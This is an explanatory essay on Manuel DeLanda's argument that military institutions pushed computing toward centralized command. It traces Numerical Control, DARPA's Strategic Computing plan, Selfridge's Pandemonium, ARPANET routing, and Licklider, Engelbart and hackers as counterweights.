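# Manuel DeLanda on decentralized computing, hackers and interface design against military control

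## What did DeLanda mean by military control of computing?

Manuel DeLanda is a philosopher, born in Mexico City in 1952, who moved to New York in the mid-1970s. He made underground films and wrote 3D graphics software there, and later taught at Columbia University and the Pratt Institute. His first book, *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), is a history of how armies organize people, weapons and information, from the siege guns of the Renaissance to the battle-management computers and reconnaissance satellites of the late twentieth century. He argues that the American armed forces supported computing through its early years and pushed it toward an arrangement already familiar to armies, in which decisions are made at the centre and people lower down decide as little as possible.

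DeLanda wrote the book outside the universities. Erik Davis, reviewing it in the *Voice Literary Supplement* (1992), described him as an outsider who earned his living from computer graphics for advertising. DeLanda imagines a robot historian of the future who traces its own ancestry and has little interest in great inventors or generals. In its account, humans are "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers", a phrase Davis quotes, and are needed only because the machines cannot yet reproduce by themselves. This lets DeLanda set individual motives aside and follow what armies, arsenals and laboratories did to machines over several centuries. It also slants the story somewhat, because a robot that can write its own history comes from a future in which the machines have already won, while DeLanda himself thought the outcome was open.

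### The machinic phylum

DeLanda traces the robot's ancestry back to something much older than machines, the "machinic phylum", a term he took from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Davis quotes his definition of it as "the overall set of self-organizing processes in the universe". Living things and technology both draw on these processes. A process is self-organizing when order appears among many parts without a plan or a leader. This typically happens at a critical point, a value of some quantity (such as temperature or rate of flow) at which the behaviour of the whole changes abruptly.

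One of his examples is the chemical clock, in which a chemist feeds several reactants into a stirred vessel. At many feed rates the mixture settles to one steady colour. Past a threshold, the molecules synchronise and the whole mixture alternates between two colours at regular intervals, without any external timing. DeLanda said in *De Landa Destratified*, a 1992 interview with *Mondo 2000*, that the first person to observe such reactions could not publish his work in the 1950s because spontaneous order in plain matter seemed so implausible.

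DeLanda connects military control to the way people make things. In *The Machinic Phylum* (1997), he describes a blacksmith who heats, hammers and quenches a metal with tendencies of its own until a shape emerges. He contrasts this with a view of matter as inert, given its form from outside as if by command. Such commands could come, for example, from a military engineer in an eighteenth-century arsenal. A good field commander, he argues, works more like the blacksmith.

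The physics gives DeLanda's argument only limited support, and he seems to have known it. In the teaching outline *Manuel DeLanda*, John Protevi notes that DeLanda admits extending self-organization to societies is still an analogy. Chemists can write and test equations for the chemical clock, but nobody has equations of that kind for an army, so the case about command and computers has to rest on the historical evidence.

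### Two ways to run an army

An army acts on information that is late, incomplete and partly wrong. The weather changes, units lose morale, the enemy does something unexpected, and plans fail through bad luck. Military writers since Clausewitz have called all this friction. According to Protevi's summary, DeLanda asks where in the organization the resulting uncertainty ends up.

When headquarters makes every decision, each unit must report its situation and wait for orders. By the time an order arrives, the situation has changed. The order must also be very explicit, because the people who receive it have no authority to fill in the gaps. Headquarters responds by asking for more reports, which pile up faster than any staff can read them, so the attempt to remove uncertainty at the top increases it for the army as a whole.

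The alternative is to let lower ranks decide. DeLanda's model is the German tradition of mission-type tactics, *Auftragstaktik*, in which a commander states what a unit must achieve and leaves the unit's own officers to work out how. Each level then handles a share of the uncertainty, close to the events that cause it. According to the article *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, only the intent is central in the original Prussian understanding, and centralizing more than the minimum is at odds with it. The article also argues that "decentralized execution" means little on its own, since Russian doctrine has it too, and that what matters is who decides.

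Protevi's outline gives DeLanda's main example, the Blitzkrieg of the Second World War. Radio linked aircraft, tanks, mobile artillery and infantry, while initiative moved down the ranks, an arrangement that depended on trust in the soldiers. Commanders of the drilled armies of the eighteenth century lacked that trust. They filled the ranks with beggars, displaced peasants and convicts, whose loyalty they could not count on, and they distrusted their aristocratic officers too. They therefore concentrated command at the top and moved the troops as solid blocks, which could hardly respond to anything new once a battle had begun. DeLanda thus recognizes that commanders had reasons to centralize. A decentralized army also still takes its aims from above, and the German army of 1940 served a dictatorship.

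DeLanda still held this position in the interview *1000 Years of War* (2003). He named the drive to remove humans from the decision-making loop as a theme of the book, and said he wanted soldiers in the field with access to real-time information to have more power to decide than their superiors at the Pentagon. He added that an army is more brittle when its planners monopolize technical knowledge. He has also said this directly to officers. Tom Tyler's annotated bibliography, *Manuel Delanda*, includes a 1998 lecture at the Army's School for Advanced Military Studies at Fort Leavenworth.

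### From the drill square to the machine shop

DeLanda sets out the path from armies to technology most plainly in *Economics, Computers and the War Machine* (1998). He begins with Maurice of Nassau, the Dutch commander who broke the handling of a firearm into small movements (load, aim, fire), redesigned them for efficiency, and drilled his soldiers until they performed them in unison. DeLanda dates this to the 1560s, which must be a slip, since Maurice was born in 1567 and made his reforms in the 1590s. Even with the corrected date, an army was doing something very similar to "scientific management" three centuries before Frederick Taylor timed factory workers. The drill made the soldiers far more effective as a body, but each of them lost control of his own actions.

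Next, French armories in the late eighteenth century tried to make interchangeable parts, which would fit any weapon of the same model, and American arsenals took the effort further in the early nineteenth. Such parts had to be made the same way by everyone, so engineers replaced the craftsman's flexible skill with fixed routines, enforced by constant discipline and monitoring. According to Protevi's summary, the large size of military orders also favoured producers with heavy machinery, hierarchical management and close supervision of work.

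Complex parts made in small batches, such as those for aircraft, were the one area mass production had not changed, and they still depended on skilled machinists as late as the Second World War. Numerical Control, the method of running machine tools from coded instructions, ended that dependence. DeLanda treats it as the best example of direct military influence on computing.

The military's role began with funding. During the 1950s the US Air Force paid for the research and development, and then for the software, its contractors' purchases of the machines, and the training of operators and programmers. Contractors therefore did not have to be convinced that the system would pay for itself.

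An engineer then draws the part, and the drawing is coded as data on cards or in electronic storage. The data direct the machine's drilling, milling and boring. A program written by someone else now determines what a machinist used to decide at the bench, such as the order of the cuts and the path of the tool. To make a different part, the firm changes the software, not the hardware. Numerical Control therefore keeps the flexibility that the assembly line had sacrificed, but gives it to whoever controls the program.

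At first, the machinist has fewer decisions to make. Over the years, skills that nobody practises disappear, and workers lose any practical ability to take back control of the process. DeLanda relies for this argument on the historian David Noble, who described the aim as "a shortening of the chain of command" and observed that management could now bypass the worker and communicate with the machine, which could then set the worker's pace.

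DeLanda's charge is that military institutions shaped how computers were used in peacetime. He accepts that the computer would have come without the Second World War, which in this case only sped up its development. He also distinguishes military products that are useful to civilians, such as the canned food Napoleon supported, from military production methods, which bring a command structure into the factory.

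DeLanda himself raises the objection that taking control away from workers looks like ordinary capitalism, and that the Air Force may only have been serving the economic system. His reply draws on the historian Fernand Braudel, who found that large banks, wholesalers and long-distance traders already exercised economic power in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, alongside feudal institutions and alongside small producers and shopkeepers who had no such power. If that is right, there was never a single "capitalist system" that could determine the roles of other institutions. DeLanda proposes studying "institutional ecologies", mixtures of organizations that influence one another, in which armies are a large and fairly independent member.

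His cases support the independence. The Arsenal of Venice was the largest industrial complex in Europe in the fifteenth century. Military engineers helped create the first American railroads. The historian Charles O'Connell, whom DeLanda quotes, found that railroad management came to closely resemble the Army's, with staff bureaus, written regulations and standard reports. Later corporations copied the railroads.

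DeLanda's reply shows that armies were not just servants of business, but it doesn't show that business would have left the machinists alone. In Noble's own description, management gains the power to bypass the worker. The Air Force paid for the early machines, but the profit motive is still a plausible explanation for why private firms went on wanting them. DeLanda's more careful wording allows for this. He writes that influence ran in several directions and that military institutions supplied much of the momentum.

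### Strategic Computing and the choice at the interface

By the time DeLanda was writing, the Pentagon had a far more ambitious project than machine tools. *Strategic Computing* (1983) is the founding plan of a program by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced research for the US military. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years and chose three applications to drive the research: an autonomous vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help aircrew, and a battle-management system for a naval carrier group. The agency had spent over $1 billion by 1993, according to the online defence magazine *War on the Rocks*.

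DARPA explained the need with a story about a radar whose software could track aircraft as they manoeuvred. An enemy who owned the same model sent in planes in groups of four, which split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of each group and lost all four planes. The forces on the spot could see what was wrong but could not change the program. Programmers at home wrote a correction, which took several days to reach the field.

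The proposed remedy was the expert system, software that stores human know-how as rules. Protevi's outline of DeLanda's second chapter divides the design into three parts. The knowledge base contains the rules, for instance "if a group of aircraft splits, follow each one separately". The inference engine finds the rules whose conditions match the current facts, adds their conclusions to those facts and repeats the process. The user interface lets a person ask questions and receive answers. DARPA stressed that such a system could explain how it had reached a conclusion, and that people could change its knowledge base quickly when circumstances changed.

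DeLanda finds the political choice in the third part. The same rules and engine can serve two different arrangements. A person can question, overrule or act on a conclusion sent to a screen, but has no such role when the conclusion goes straight to a weapon. The knowledge base doesn't determine which arrangement the designers will build. In a passage that Gareth Branwyn reproduces in a review for *Street Tech*, DeLanda warns that expert systems could stop being "mere mechanical advisers" and acquire "executive capabilities", and that pooling expertise in central knowledge banks would encourage commanders to replace human experts altogether.

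DARPA's plan contains both arrangements. The agency looked forward to "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions. It also promised machines that would leave people free to define objectives and make judgments, which is close to the partnership the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had proposed in 1960. It reported that commanders worried about autonomous systems during the transition from peace to war, when the rules of engagement can change quickly. It expected defence against nuclear missiles to rely almost completely on automation, and gave speed as the reason.

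This is better evidence that the military had a choice of directions than that it had one fixed intention. The radar story resembles DeLanda's own examples, because the people in the field had the knowledge but the power to act on it was across an ocean. DARPA saw the same weakness he did, but it proposed cleverer software, while he wanted to give the people on the spot more discretion.

### Predatory machines

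DeLanda thought the first road ended in what he called the predatory machine, a weapon that selects and attacks human targets on its own, now usually called an autonomous weapon. Will Warner, in a hostile review for *Technology Review* (1993), explains the distinction behind this warning. A laser-guided bomb or a cruise missile is only "smart", because people choose its target. The new weapons would assess threats, pick targets and decide whether and when to attack. DeLanda described them as "actually predatory" and "designed to hunt human beings and destroy them".

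DeLanda cited two prototypes of autonomous weapons. BRAVE 3000 was a drone that flew into enemy airspace, provoked a radar into switching on, and homed in on the signal to destroy it. He put the drone's "deciding" in quotation marks, and it targeted radar stations, not people. PROWLER, an unmanned armed vehicle, was a closer example because DeLanda described it as able to treat humans as prey. He conceded that perfecting such weapons would take "radical new breakthroughs" in artificial intelligence and might lie far in the future.

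Warner agreed about the breakthroughs and said the obstacle was perception, because computers of the time could reason fairly well about a situation described to them but could not make out a battlefield for themselves. He expected versions of both weapons anyway, because engineers would narrow the task until it became feasible. PROWLER, for example, might never master a battlefield but could patrol a perimeter. This makes DeLanda's threshold harder to watch for, since a weapon can cross it in one narrow job long before it does so in general.

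Warner and DeLanda disagree mainly on moral grounds. Warner wanted robot weapons if they would spare soldiers, and complained that DeLanda never weighed the danger of the machines against the slaughter that comes from sending people. DeLanda's remarks in 2003 amount to an answer. He said the danger begins when people who do not go to war make the decisions, because soldiers who do the killing and dying are never so careless. Warner partly agreed, allowing that a country might be tempted into recklessness if almost no one on its own side would be killed.

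In the closing argument that Branwyn quotes, DeLanda rejected viruses and other electronic attacks, and said that the techniques behind robotic intelligence could also "make the dream of a people-computer partnership a reality". He looked for the beginnings of that partnership in the work of Licklider, the engineer Douglas Engelbart and the hackers, and in programs and networks that ran without a central controller. He thought the opportunity would be brief, lasting from the arrival of a new kind of machine until armies worked out a doctrine for using it.

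## How can a program or a network work without a central controller?

DeLanda explained how programs and networks came to run without a central controller through a history of control. Control over a process first moved from the worker's body to hardware, then to software, then to the data the software works on, and finally, through sensors, to events outside the machine. As control moved, machines became more flexible and people had fewer chances to intervene.

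### From the loom to the sensor

Protevi's outline of DeLanda's second chapter begins the history of software in 1805, with Jacquard's loom. On older pattern looms, an assistant pulled cords to raise the right threads before each pass of the shuttle. Jacquard transferred that work to a chain of punched cards, one for each pass. Where a card had a hole, a needle went through it and a hook lifted the thread; otherwise the card pushed the needle back and the thread stayed down. A weaver could change the pattern by changing the cards, but the loom always ran through them in the same order.

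Charles Babbage, who designed a card-driven calculating engine in the 1830s, added conditional branching. The machine tests a result, and the outcome determines which instruction comes next. According to the outline, this changed the cards from an "abstract worker" to an "abstract manager".

As programs grew longer, programmers divided them into subroutines, each of which does one job, such as sorting a list. A master program calls a subroutine, waits for it to finish and then takes back control. This arrangement resembles the centralized army in DeLanda's military history and has a similar weakness, because the programmer has to foresee every situation and write instructions for it.

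DeLanda's next step is to move control into the data. A demon is a small program that monitors shared data and acts when its own pattern appears, without a master program calling it. A spreadsheet works in a roughly similar way. When someone changes a number, every formula that depends on it recalculates without the user having to list the steps.

The data can also come from a sensor, such as a microphone or a radar, so that an event in the outside world can set off a demon. In the outline, this is the late twentieth-century stage.

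DeLanda uses "control" to mean two different things here. A demon's data determine when it acts and in what order relative to the others, but the programmer still decides in advance what it looks for and what it does, unless the system can learn. So the programmer keeps a good deal of power, even in a program without a central controller.

### Selfridge's Pandemonium

The best-known early design of this kind came from Oliver Selfridge, who had studied mathematics at MIT under Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) proposed a model for recognizing patterns that nobody can fully specify in advance, such as handwriting. No programmer could list every shape that people will accept as an A.

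Selfridge made many small parts work in parallel because this is often an easier and more natural way to handle data, and because "quasi-independent modules" are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. He told Phil Husbands, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge* (2008), that the name Pandemonium came from Milton's *Paradise Lost*.

The system has four layers:

- Data demons hold the incoming image and pass it on.
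- Computational demons each measure one feature of the image, such as a crossbar, and give it a score.
- Cognitive demons each stand for one possible answer. Each multiplies every feature score by a weight, which expresses how strongly that feature counts for or against its answer, and adds up the results.
- A decision demon picks the answer with the highest total. Selfridge pictured the cognitive demons shrieking, with the decision demon choosing the loudest.

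Suppose the system has to decide whether a shape is an A or an H, and the computational demons have scored three features.

| Feature | Score | Weight for A | Result for A | Weight for H | Result for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed top | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Crossbar | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Parallel sides | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | | 0.4 |

The answer is A. The crossbar made no difference, because both letters have one and both demons give it the same weight.

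A sloppier A might score 0.3 for a pointed top, 1.0 for the crossbar and 0.6 for parallel sides. The A demon's total is 1.0 and the H demon's is 1.9, so the system wrongly picks H. If the weight for parallel sides falls from 2 to 1 in the H demon and rises from −1 to 0 in the A demon, the totals become 1.3 for H and 1.6 for A, and the system correctly picks A.

Selfridge used hill climbing to find such changes. The program alters the weights slightly, checks whether its answers on a set of examples improve, and keeps the changes that help. It needs a whole set because a change that corrects its reading of one bad A could make it misread several good Hs. The method can get stuck at a point where every small change makes the results worse, even if much better weights exist further away.

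Selfridge also wanted the system to revise its own features. If a computational demon contributed little to the answers, the program would drop it and make a new one by altering or combining more useful demons. The programmer would then no longer choose every feature.

Selfridge tried the system on Morse code sent by hand. It had to tell dots from dashes, which is hard because operators vary the length of both.

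Pandemonium still has a centre of a kind, since one decision demon makes the final choice. Unlike a master program, this demon only compares numbers. It has no information about crossbars or letters and does not direct the other demons, so an engineer can add a cognitive demon for a new letter without redesigning the decision demon. The parallelism was also partly a feature of the design rather than the hardware, because an ordinary computer of the 1950s could only imitate many demons by running them one after another.

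Selfridge told Husbands in 2006 that people liked the idea, "but nobody uses it". That is no longer a fair description, and may not have been one then. Many modern image classifiers compute weighted sums in layers and pick the answer with the highest score. They find their weights more efficiently, by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error.

### What sets each part in motion

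By the time DeLanda wrote, programmers had several ways to reduce a master program's control, which differ in what makes a part of the program act. A hypothetical air-traffic program that has to respond when an unidentified aircraft appears can illustrate these differences.

If the programmer uses subroutines, the master program reads the radar, calls the identification routine, waits for it to finish, and then calls the display routine. If an aircraft appears while the display routine is running, the master program doesn't respond until it reads the radar again.

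In object-oriented programming, each aircraft is a separate unit of software with its own data (position, speed, identity) and its own procedures for changing them. It acts when another unit sends it a message, such as "update your position". The sender doesn't depend on how the unit does this, so a programmer can add helicopters, which move differently, without rewriting everything else. But a unit still needs a message before it acts, and in most object-oriented languages the sender then waits for an answer, much as a master program waits for a subroutine. The technique therefore distributes data and procedures more than control over when to act.

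A production system comes closer to demons. The rule-based expert systems in DARPA's Strategic Computing plan were production systems. When a radar adds "unidentified aircraft, 40 kilometres" to the shared store of facts, every rule whose condition matches becomes a candidate to act. No part of the program has to call a rule by name, so a programmer can add a new rule without finding every place that should call it.

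But several rules may match at once. One might call for radioing the pilot and another for alerting a human controller. The program that runs the rules must then choose between them, perhaps by preferring the most specific condition or the most recent fact. That program is a small central controller, comparable to the decision demon.

This flexibility makes a program harder to predict. A programmer can follow a master program's steps by reading its code, but the order in which rules apply depends on the facts that arrive. With a few hundred rules, nobody can test every combination.

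### How the ARPANET routed messages

The ARPANET, which DARPA (then called ARPA) started in 1969 to link its research contractors' computers, spread control across a network of machines. A telephone call at the time tied up a circuit until the call ended, even when both people were silent. The ARPANET instead sent messages as packets, short blocks of data that carried an address and shared the lines with other traffic.

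Each site had a small computer called an Interface Message Processor (IMP), built by the Massachusetts company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN). *Internet Daemons*, in its chapter *IMPs, OLIVERs, and Gateways*, describes the design as two separate subnets. The research computers, or hosts, sent and received whole messages regardless of how they travelled. The IMPs handled packets, whatever the hosts were doing.

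A host passed a message to its IMP, which divided it into packets and sent each one to a neighbouring IMP. The neighbour stored the packet, checked it for errors and sent it on. The last IMP put the message back together for the receiving host.

Each IMP chose where to send a packet next, without a central computer planning the route. In the original scheme, each IMP kept a table of the estimated delay to every destination through each of its neighbours, and neighbours exchanged their estimates more than once a second. Suppose an IMP can reach a destination through neighbour B or neighbour C. B reports a delay of 30 milliseconds from itself to the destination, and C reports 50. A queue on the line to B adds 40 milliseconds, while the line to C adds 10. The IMP sends the packet through C, for a total of 60 milliseconds instead of 70. If the line to C fails, the next packets go through B.

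The scheme depended on every IMP reporting its distances accurately. On Christmas Day 1973, a hardware fault made the IMP at Harvard report a distance of zero to every destination, so the other IMPs sent their traffic there. There was also some central supervision. BBN's engineers monitored the IMPs from a control centre and could load new software into them, and *IMPs, OLIVERs, and Gateways* notes that every IMP ran the same code at first.

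DeLanda saw a more basic limit in that only the routing was decentralized, while processor time and memory stayed under hierarchical control. A packet could get around a broken line, but the program it was meant for still ran on a host where one operating system controlled whose program ran next, for how long and with how much memory. The separation between hosts and IMPs supports his point, because the routing scheme did not control how a host used its resources.

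Later designers took decentralization further, but still only for communication. In 1974, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the protocol that developed into TCP/IP, the common rules of the Internet. It moved important decisions about transmission from the IMPs to programs on the hosts. A BBN engineer had suggested a central registry for the numbers that direct messages to the right program. Cerf and Kahn rejected the idea, arguing that "interprocess communication should not require centralized control".

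### Did nuclear war shape the network?

DeLanda held the common but mistaken belief that the network was decentralized so that it could survive a nuclear attack. That was the reason for decentralizing a different network, which was never built.

In the early 1960s, Paul Baran worked on this problem as an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US military. In a centralized network, an enemy can cut off everyone by destroying the main switching point. Baran proposed a mesh of equal nodes that would break messages into blocks and send each block along any surviving path. Rhizome's *Ether 5 ARPANET* recounts that he wanted the nodes in the countryside, away from likely targets.

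ARPA had a more mundane reason for linking computers. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, a review essay on histories of the Internet, describes the problem Robert Taylor, the head of ARPA's computing office, faced in 1966. The room next to his office had three terminals, each connected to a different distant computer and each with its own commands. Taylor wanted to link the machines so researchers could share expensive equipment, and his boss gave him a million dollars to start.

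The two projects were linked through Lawrence Roberts, who ran the ARPANET project for Taylor. He read Baran's reports in 1967 and later recalled that "suddenly I learned how to route packets". Even so, Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon, whose history the essay reviews, insist that the ARPANET "had nothing to do with supporting or surviving war".

They are right about Taylor's purpose, but they make the network sound more civilian than it was. Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, in another history under review, point out that ARPA created its computing office in 1962 because the Kennedy administration wanted better military command and control, and trace the agency's networking experiments to that concern.

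The physical network is good evidence against DeLanda's version, because a designer whose main worry was nuclear attack is unlikely to have started with such a layout. ARPA put the IMPs where its researchers were, at universities and laboratories, and connected them over lines leased from telephone companies, whose centralized networks Baran considered vulnerable. Among the first four sites, Utah was linked only to the Stanford Research Institute, so the loss of that one IMP in California would have cut Utah off.

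By 1980, when the Defense Department adopted TCP/IP for its own operations, survival was again a selling point. The protocol's supporters could tell officers that it was "reliable, available, and survivable", a phrase the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media quotes from the historian Peter Salus. DeLanda's claim therefore fits part of the network's technical origins and some of its later appeal to the military, but not ARPA's reason for building it.

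The same essay also gives some evidence for DeLanda's view. According to Norberg and O'Neill, defence officials were suspicious of the new network at first because subordinates could use it to send messages without a commander's approval. The network was built to share computers, but it seemed to threaten the chain of command. Baran's design, however, could have helped a headquarters keep giving orders after an attack because it had no centre. Whether a network has a central switch therefore does not determine whether the organization using it has a central command.

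### Demons in a weapon

This separation complicates DeLanda's contrast between decentralized computing and military control. A weapon that follows a fixed list of steps is not much use against a moving enemy, because its designers can't know in what order things will happen. Demons suit this job well because each one waits for its own trigger, such as a radar signal, an obstacle or a drop in fuel, and then acts. This flexibility also lets the weapon respond to its surroundings without a human, as a predatory machine would need to.

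DeLanda was aware of this. Protevi's outline lists parallel software, in which the nature of the problem triggers the machine's response, under the heading "Humans lose control". Demons also came from within the military world. Before he presented Pandemonium, Selfridge worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a centre of defence research, where he helped build a classified radio system that was hard to track or jam.

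DeLanda hoped to turn the military's dependence on such techniques against it. A review of the 1991 book on the website Dreamflesh describes his strategy as exploiting contradictions in the trend toward machine domination, including the need for decentralized control inside the technologies of centralized systems. The tension is real, but it's not clear that it weakens anyone's command. An air force can still decide where to launch a missile whose software has no master program.

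Operation Igloo White, which the US Air Force ran in Laos from 1967 to 1972, shows that a system can respond to events in the field and still fit well with central command. In the historian Paul Edwards's account, as retold by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, sensors disguised as twigs and animal droppings picked up truck noise, body heat and the smell of urine along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Computers in Thailand turned the signals into map coordinates, guided jets there and controlled the release of the bombs. The pilot might only sit and watch. Events on the trail triggered the system, whether or not its programs used anything like demons, but it was controlled from a single building.

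It also cost nearly $1 billion a year and was easy to fool. The Vietcong played tapes of truck noise and left out bags of urine, and the Air Force bombed empty jungle. A 1971 Senate report found that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in the previous year than the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. One safeguard mentioned in the outline, having people validate the data that machines collect, would have helped.

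## Why did DeLanda see interface designers and hackers as a counterweight to the military?

The pilots of Igloo White were part of the system but had almost nothing to decide. DeLanda looked for an alternative in the work of people who had designed computers around the user's decisions, above all Licklider and Engelbart. He also looked to the hackers, who took orders from nobody and wrote software because they loved the craft.

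### Licklider's division of labour

Licklider worked at BBN, which later built the ARPANET's IMPs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its title from biology. A certain fig tree cannot reproduce unless one species of insect pollinates it, and the insect's larva feeds only in the tree. Licklider hoped people and computers would soon depend on each other as closely.

Licklider contrasted this with two existing arrangements. In older machinery, the operator supplied all the direction and the machine extended the operator's arm or eye. In some large control systems, automation had replaced most of the operators, and those who remained did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. Licklider called such systems "semi-automatic", probably thinking of SAGE, the Air Force's Semi-Automatic Ground Environment for air defence. The people in them were there to help the machine, which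 is close to what DeLanda feared thirty years later.

J. C. R. Licklider began his case for a better way of using computers with a study of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, for example by finding information, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the results comparable and then saw the answer in seconds. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

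Licklider admitted that studying only himself gave him an inadequate sample, so the figure of 85 per cent is weak evidence. But his argument depends only on the more modest claim that clerical work takes up much of researchers' time and limits what they attempt.

He proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. People would also handle very unlikely situations, because no programmer will have written instructions for all of them and their combined probability is often too large to neglect. If a system faces a thousand independent events, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year, the chance that at least one will happen is about 63 per cent.

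Licklider also wanted to change how people instruct computers. A programmer had to specify every step, whereas a person asking another person for help usually states a goal and some way of recognizing success. The difference is much like that between detailed orders and mission-type tactics, with the computer as the trusted subordinate. This change doesn't necessarily help DeLanda's case for decentralization, though, because a commander who can give a machine a goal has less need of soldiers who use their own judgment.

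Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most tasks eventually. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. The 1980 estimate was decades too early, but the order of the stages matters more here than the dates. In his notes *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) fairly reads the partnership as a possibly transient stage on the way to full automation. DeLanda hoped for something more lasting. *Out of Control* (Dery, 1993) quotes a passage from his 1991 book that describes a symbiosis in which humans and machines evolve together "for their mutual benefit". If Licklider was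 right that the partnership would be temporary, it might only postpone the removal of humans from the loop.

### From Engelbart's workstation to the personal computer

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962), who worked at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a plan for increasing people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system, in which a change to one part makes changes possible in the others. For instance, a machine that makes it easy to move passages of text around changes how a writer thinks, because the writer can put down rough ideas early and find their order later.

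Engelbart illustrated this with an architect at a screen about three feet across. The architect enters the dimensions of a building, and a computer he calls his "clerk" displays the structure, does the calculations and keeps the records. He changes whatever he dislikes in the result, and he, not the computer, decides what the building is for. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, the main focus of Engelbart's research was improving what people could do together, not technology.

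Douglas Engelbart showed a working version of his computer system in a 90-minute live demonstration in San Francisco on December 9, 1968. Using a mouse, he rearranged a shopping list on the screen, followed links between pieces of text and divided the display into sections. A colleague about 30 miles away in Menlo Park then appeared on the same screen, and the two worked on one document while they talked. The audience saw people exploring a problem with a computer in real time, when most users still handed in a stack of punched cards and waited for the results.

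It was not yet a personal computer, because everyone in Engelbart's laboratory shared one machine. It was also hard to learn. Besides the mouse, Engelbart used a keyset, which had five keys that the left hand pressed in combinations to type letters. *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, an annotated history of his work, points out that the keyset never became as popular as the mouse. Engelbart thought people would train to use powerful tools, as musicians do.

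Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Robert Taylor, who had started the ARPANET project, helped build its computer science laboratory, and several of Engelbart's colleagues moved there. In 1973 PARC's engineers completed the Alto, which gave each user their own computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, linked to others by a local network. Alan Kay's group at PARC developed Smalltalk, an object-oriented language, partly so that children could write their own programs. Xerox never put the Alto on general sale. Steve Jobs of Apple saw PARC's work in 1979, and Apple released the Macintosh in 1984, eleven years after the Alto was completed. Howard Rheingold's *Tools for Thought* (1985) warns that mass production can lag ten years or more behind research prototypes.

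Hobbyists took another route, building computers that were crude beside the Alto but that individuals could afford. In *What the Dormouse Said* (2005), John Markoff retells the popular story that Stephen Wozniak built one to share with friends at the Homebrew Computer Club, which met south of San Francisco.

DeLanda needs both traditions, interface design and hacking, but they don't fit together perfectly. Numerical Control had given power over the machine tool to whoever controlled its program. By that standard, the owner of a 1984 Macintosh had partial control. She decided which program to run and what to do with the results, so she had far more discretion than the machinist. But few owners could change the programs, and Apple had closed the case and left out the expansion slots that Wozniak had put in the Apple II. A friendly interface gave users more room for judgement within limits set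 by someone else, while hackers could change those limits.

### Hackers and escape routes

The hackers' habits took shape at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1960. Students there wrote programs for pleasure and improved one another's work without asking. They later built a time-sharing system that at first had no passwords, so anyone could read or change anyone else's files. An army could not keep secrets on such a system, but the first person to notice a bug could fix it.

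Cheap computers let people do something similar without a university. One of them was DeLanda, who had been an independent film-maker with no laboratory to support him. He told Karlo Pirc in a 1994 interview that he had bought his first computer in 1980, taught himself programming and written a 3D animation system, which he later sold to a company.

According to Branwyn, DeLanda thought the rapid spread of personal computers had rather annoyed the military, whose officers resisted equipment that let each user work independently. In a 1993 review for *Wired*, preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, Branwyn wrote that hackers and "visionary scientists" had a chance to create "escape routes" before the government and the military could "capture and enslave" technologies such as computer networks.

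According to Tyler's bibliography, DeLanda wrote about codebreaking, the intelligence agencies and early hacking in his 1986 essay *Policing the Spectrum*, and gave theorists the task of tracing "cracks and escape routes" in a system of surveillance. By 1991, on Branwyn's reading, he had given that task to people who could build things.

In DARPA's radar story, for example, someone on the spot who understood the tracking program and had permission to change it might have corrected it that night. In the 2003 interview, DeLanda similarly wanted armies to give soldiers an incentive to become "grease monkeys" or "hackers". A hacker in this sense can serve inside an army and even make it fight better, but he threatens the planners' monopoly on know-how.

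DeLanda also hoped for effects outside the army. According to Protevi's outline of the first chapter, networks of microcomputers might decentralize society and create a "collective mind". Protevi stresses in the same passage that technological development is indeterminate, so this outcome is only a possibility.

DeLanda did not want hackers to attack the military's computers. Davis quotes him on the futility of trying to dismantle the war machine "through violence (or levity)". In the book's closing pages, quoted in the Dreamflesh review, DeLanda recalls that a hacker released the first full-scale "virus" into the Internet in late 1988. It was actually a worm, a program that spreads by itself, whereas a virus attaches itself to other programs.

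Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm on November 2. Stanford University's *The Social Impact of Viruses* reports that it disabled about 6,000 computers, including machines at NASA. The worm contained no code to damage data, but it did harm by copying itself too often. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but an administrator could have faked a positive answer, so Morris made the program ignore the answer one time in seven. As a result, copies piled up until the machines could do nothing else. Morris could not call the worm back because it had no central controller.

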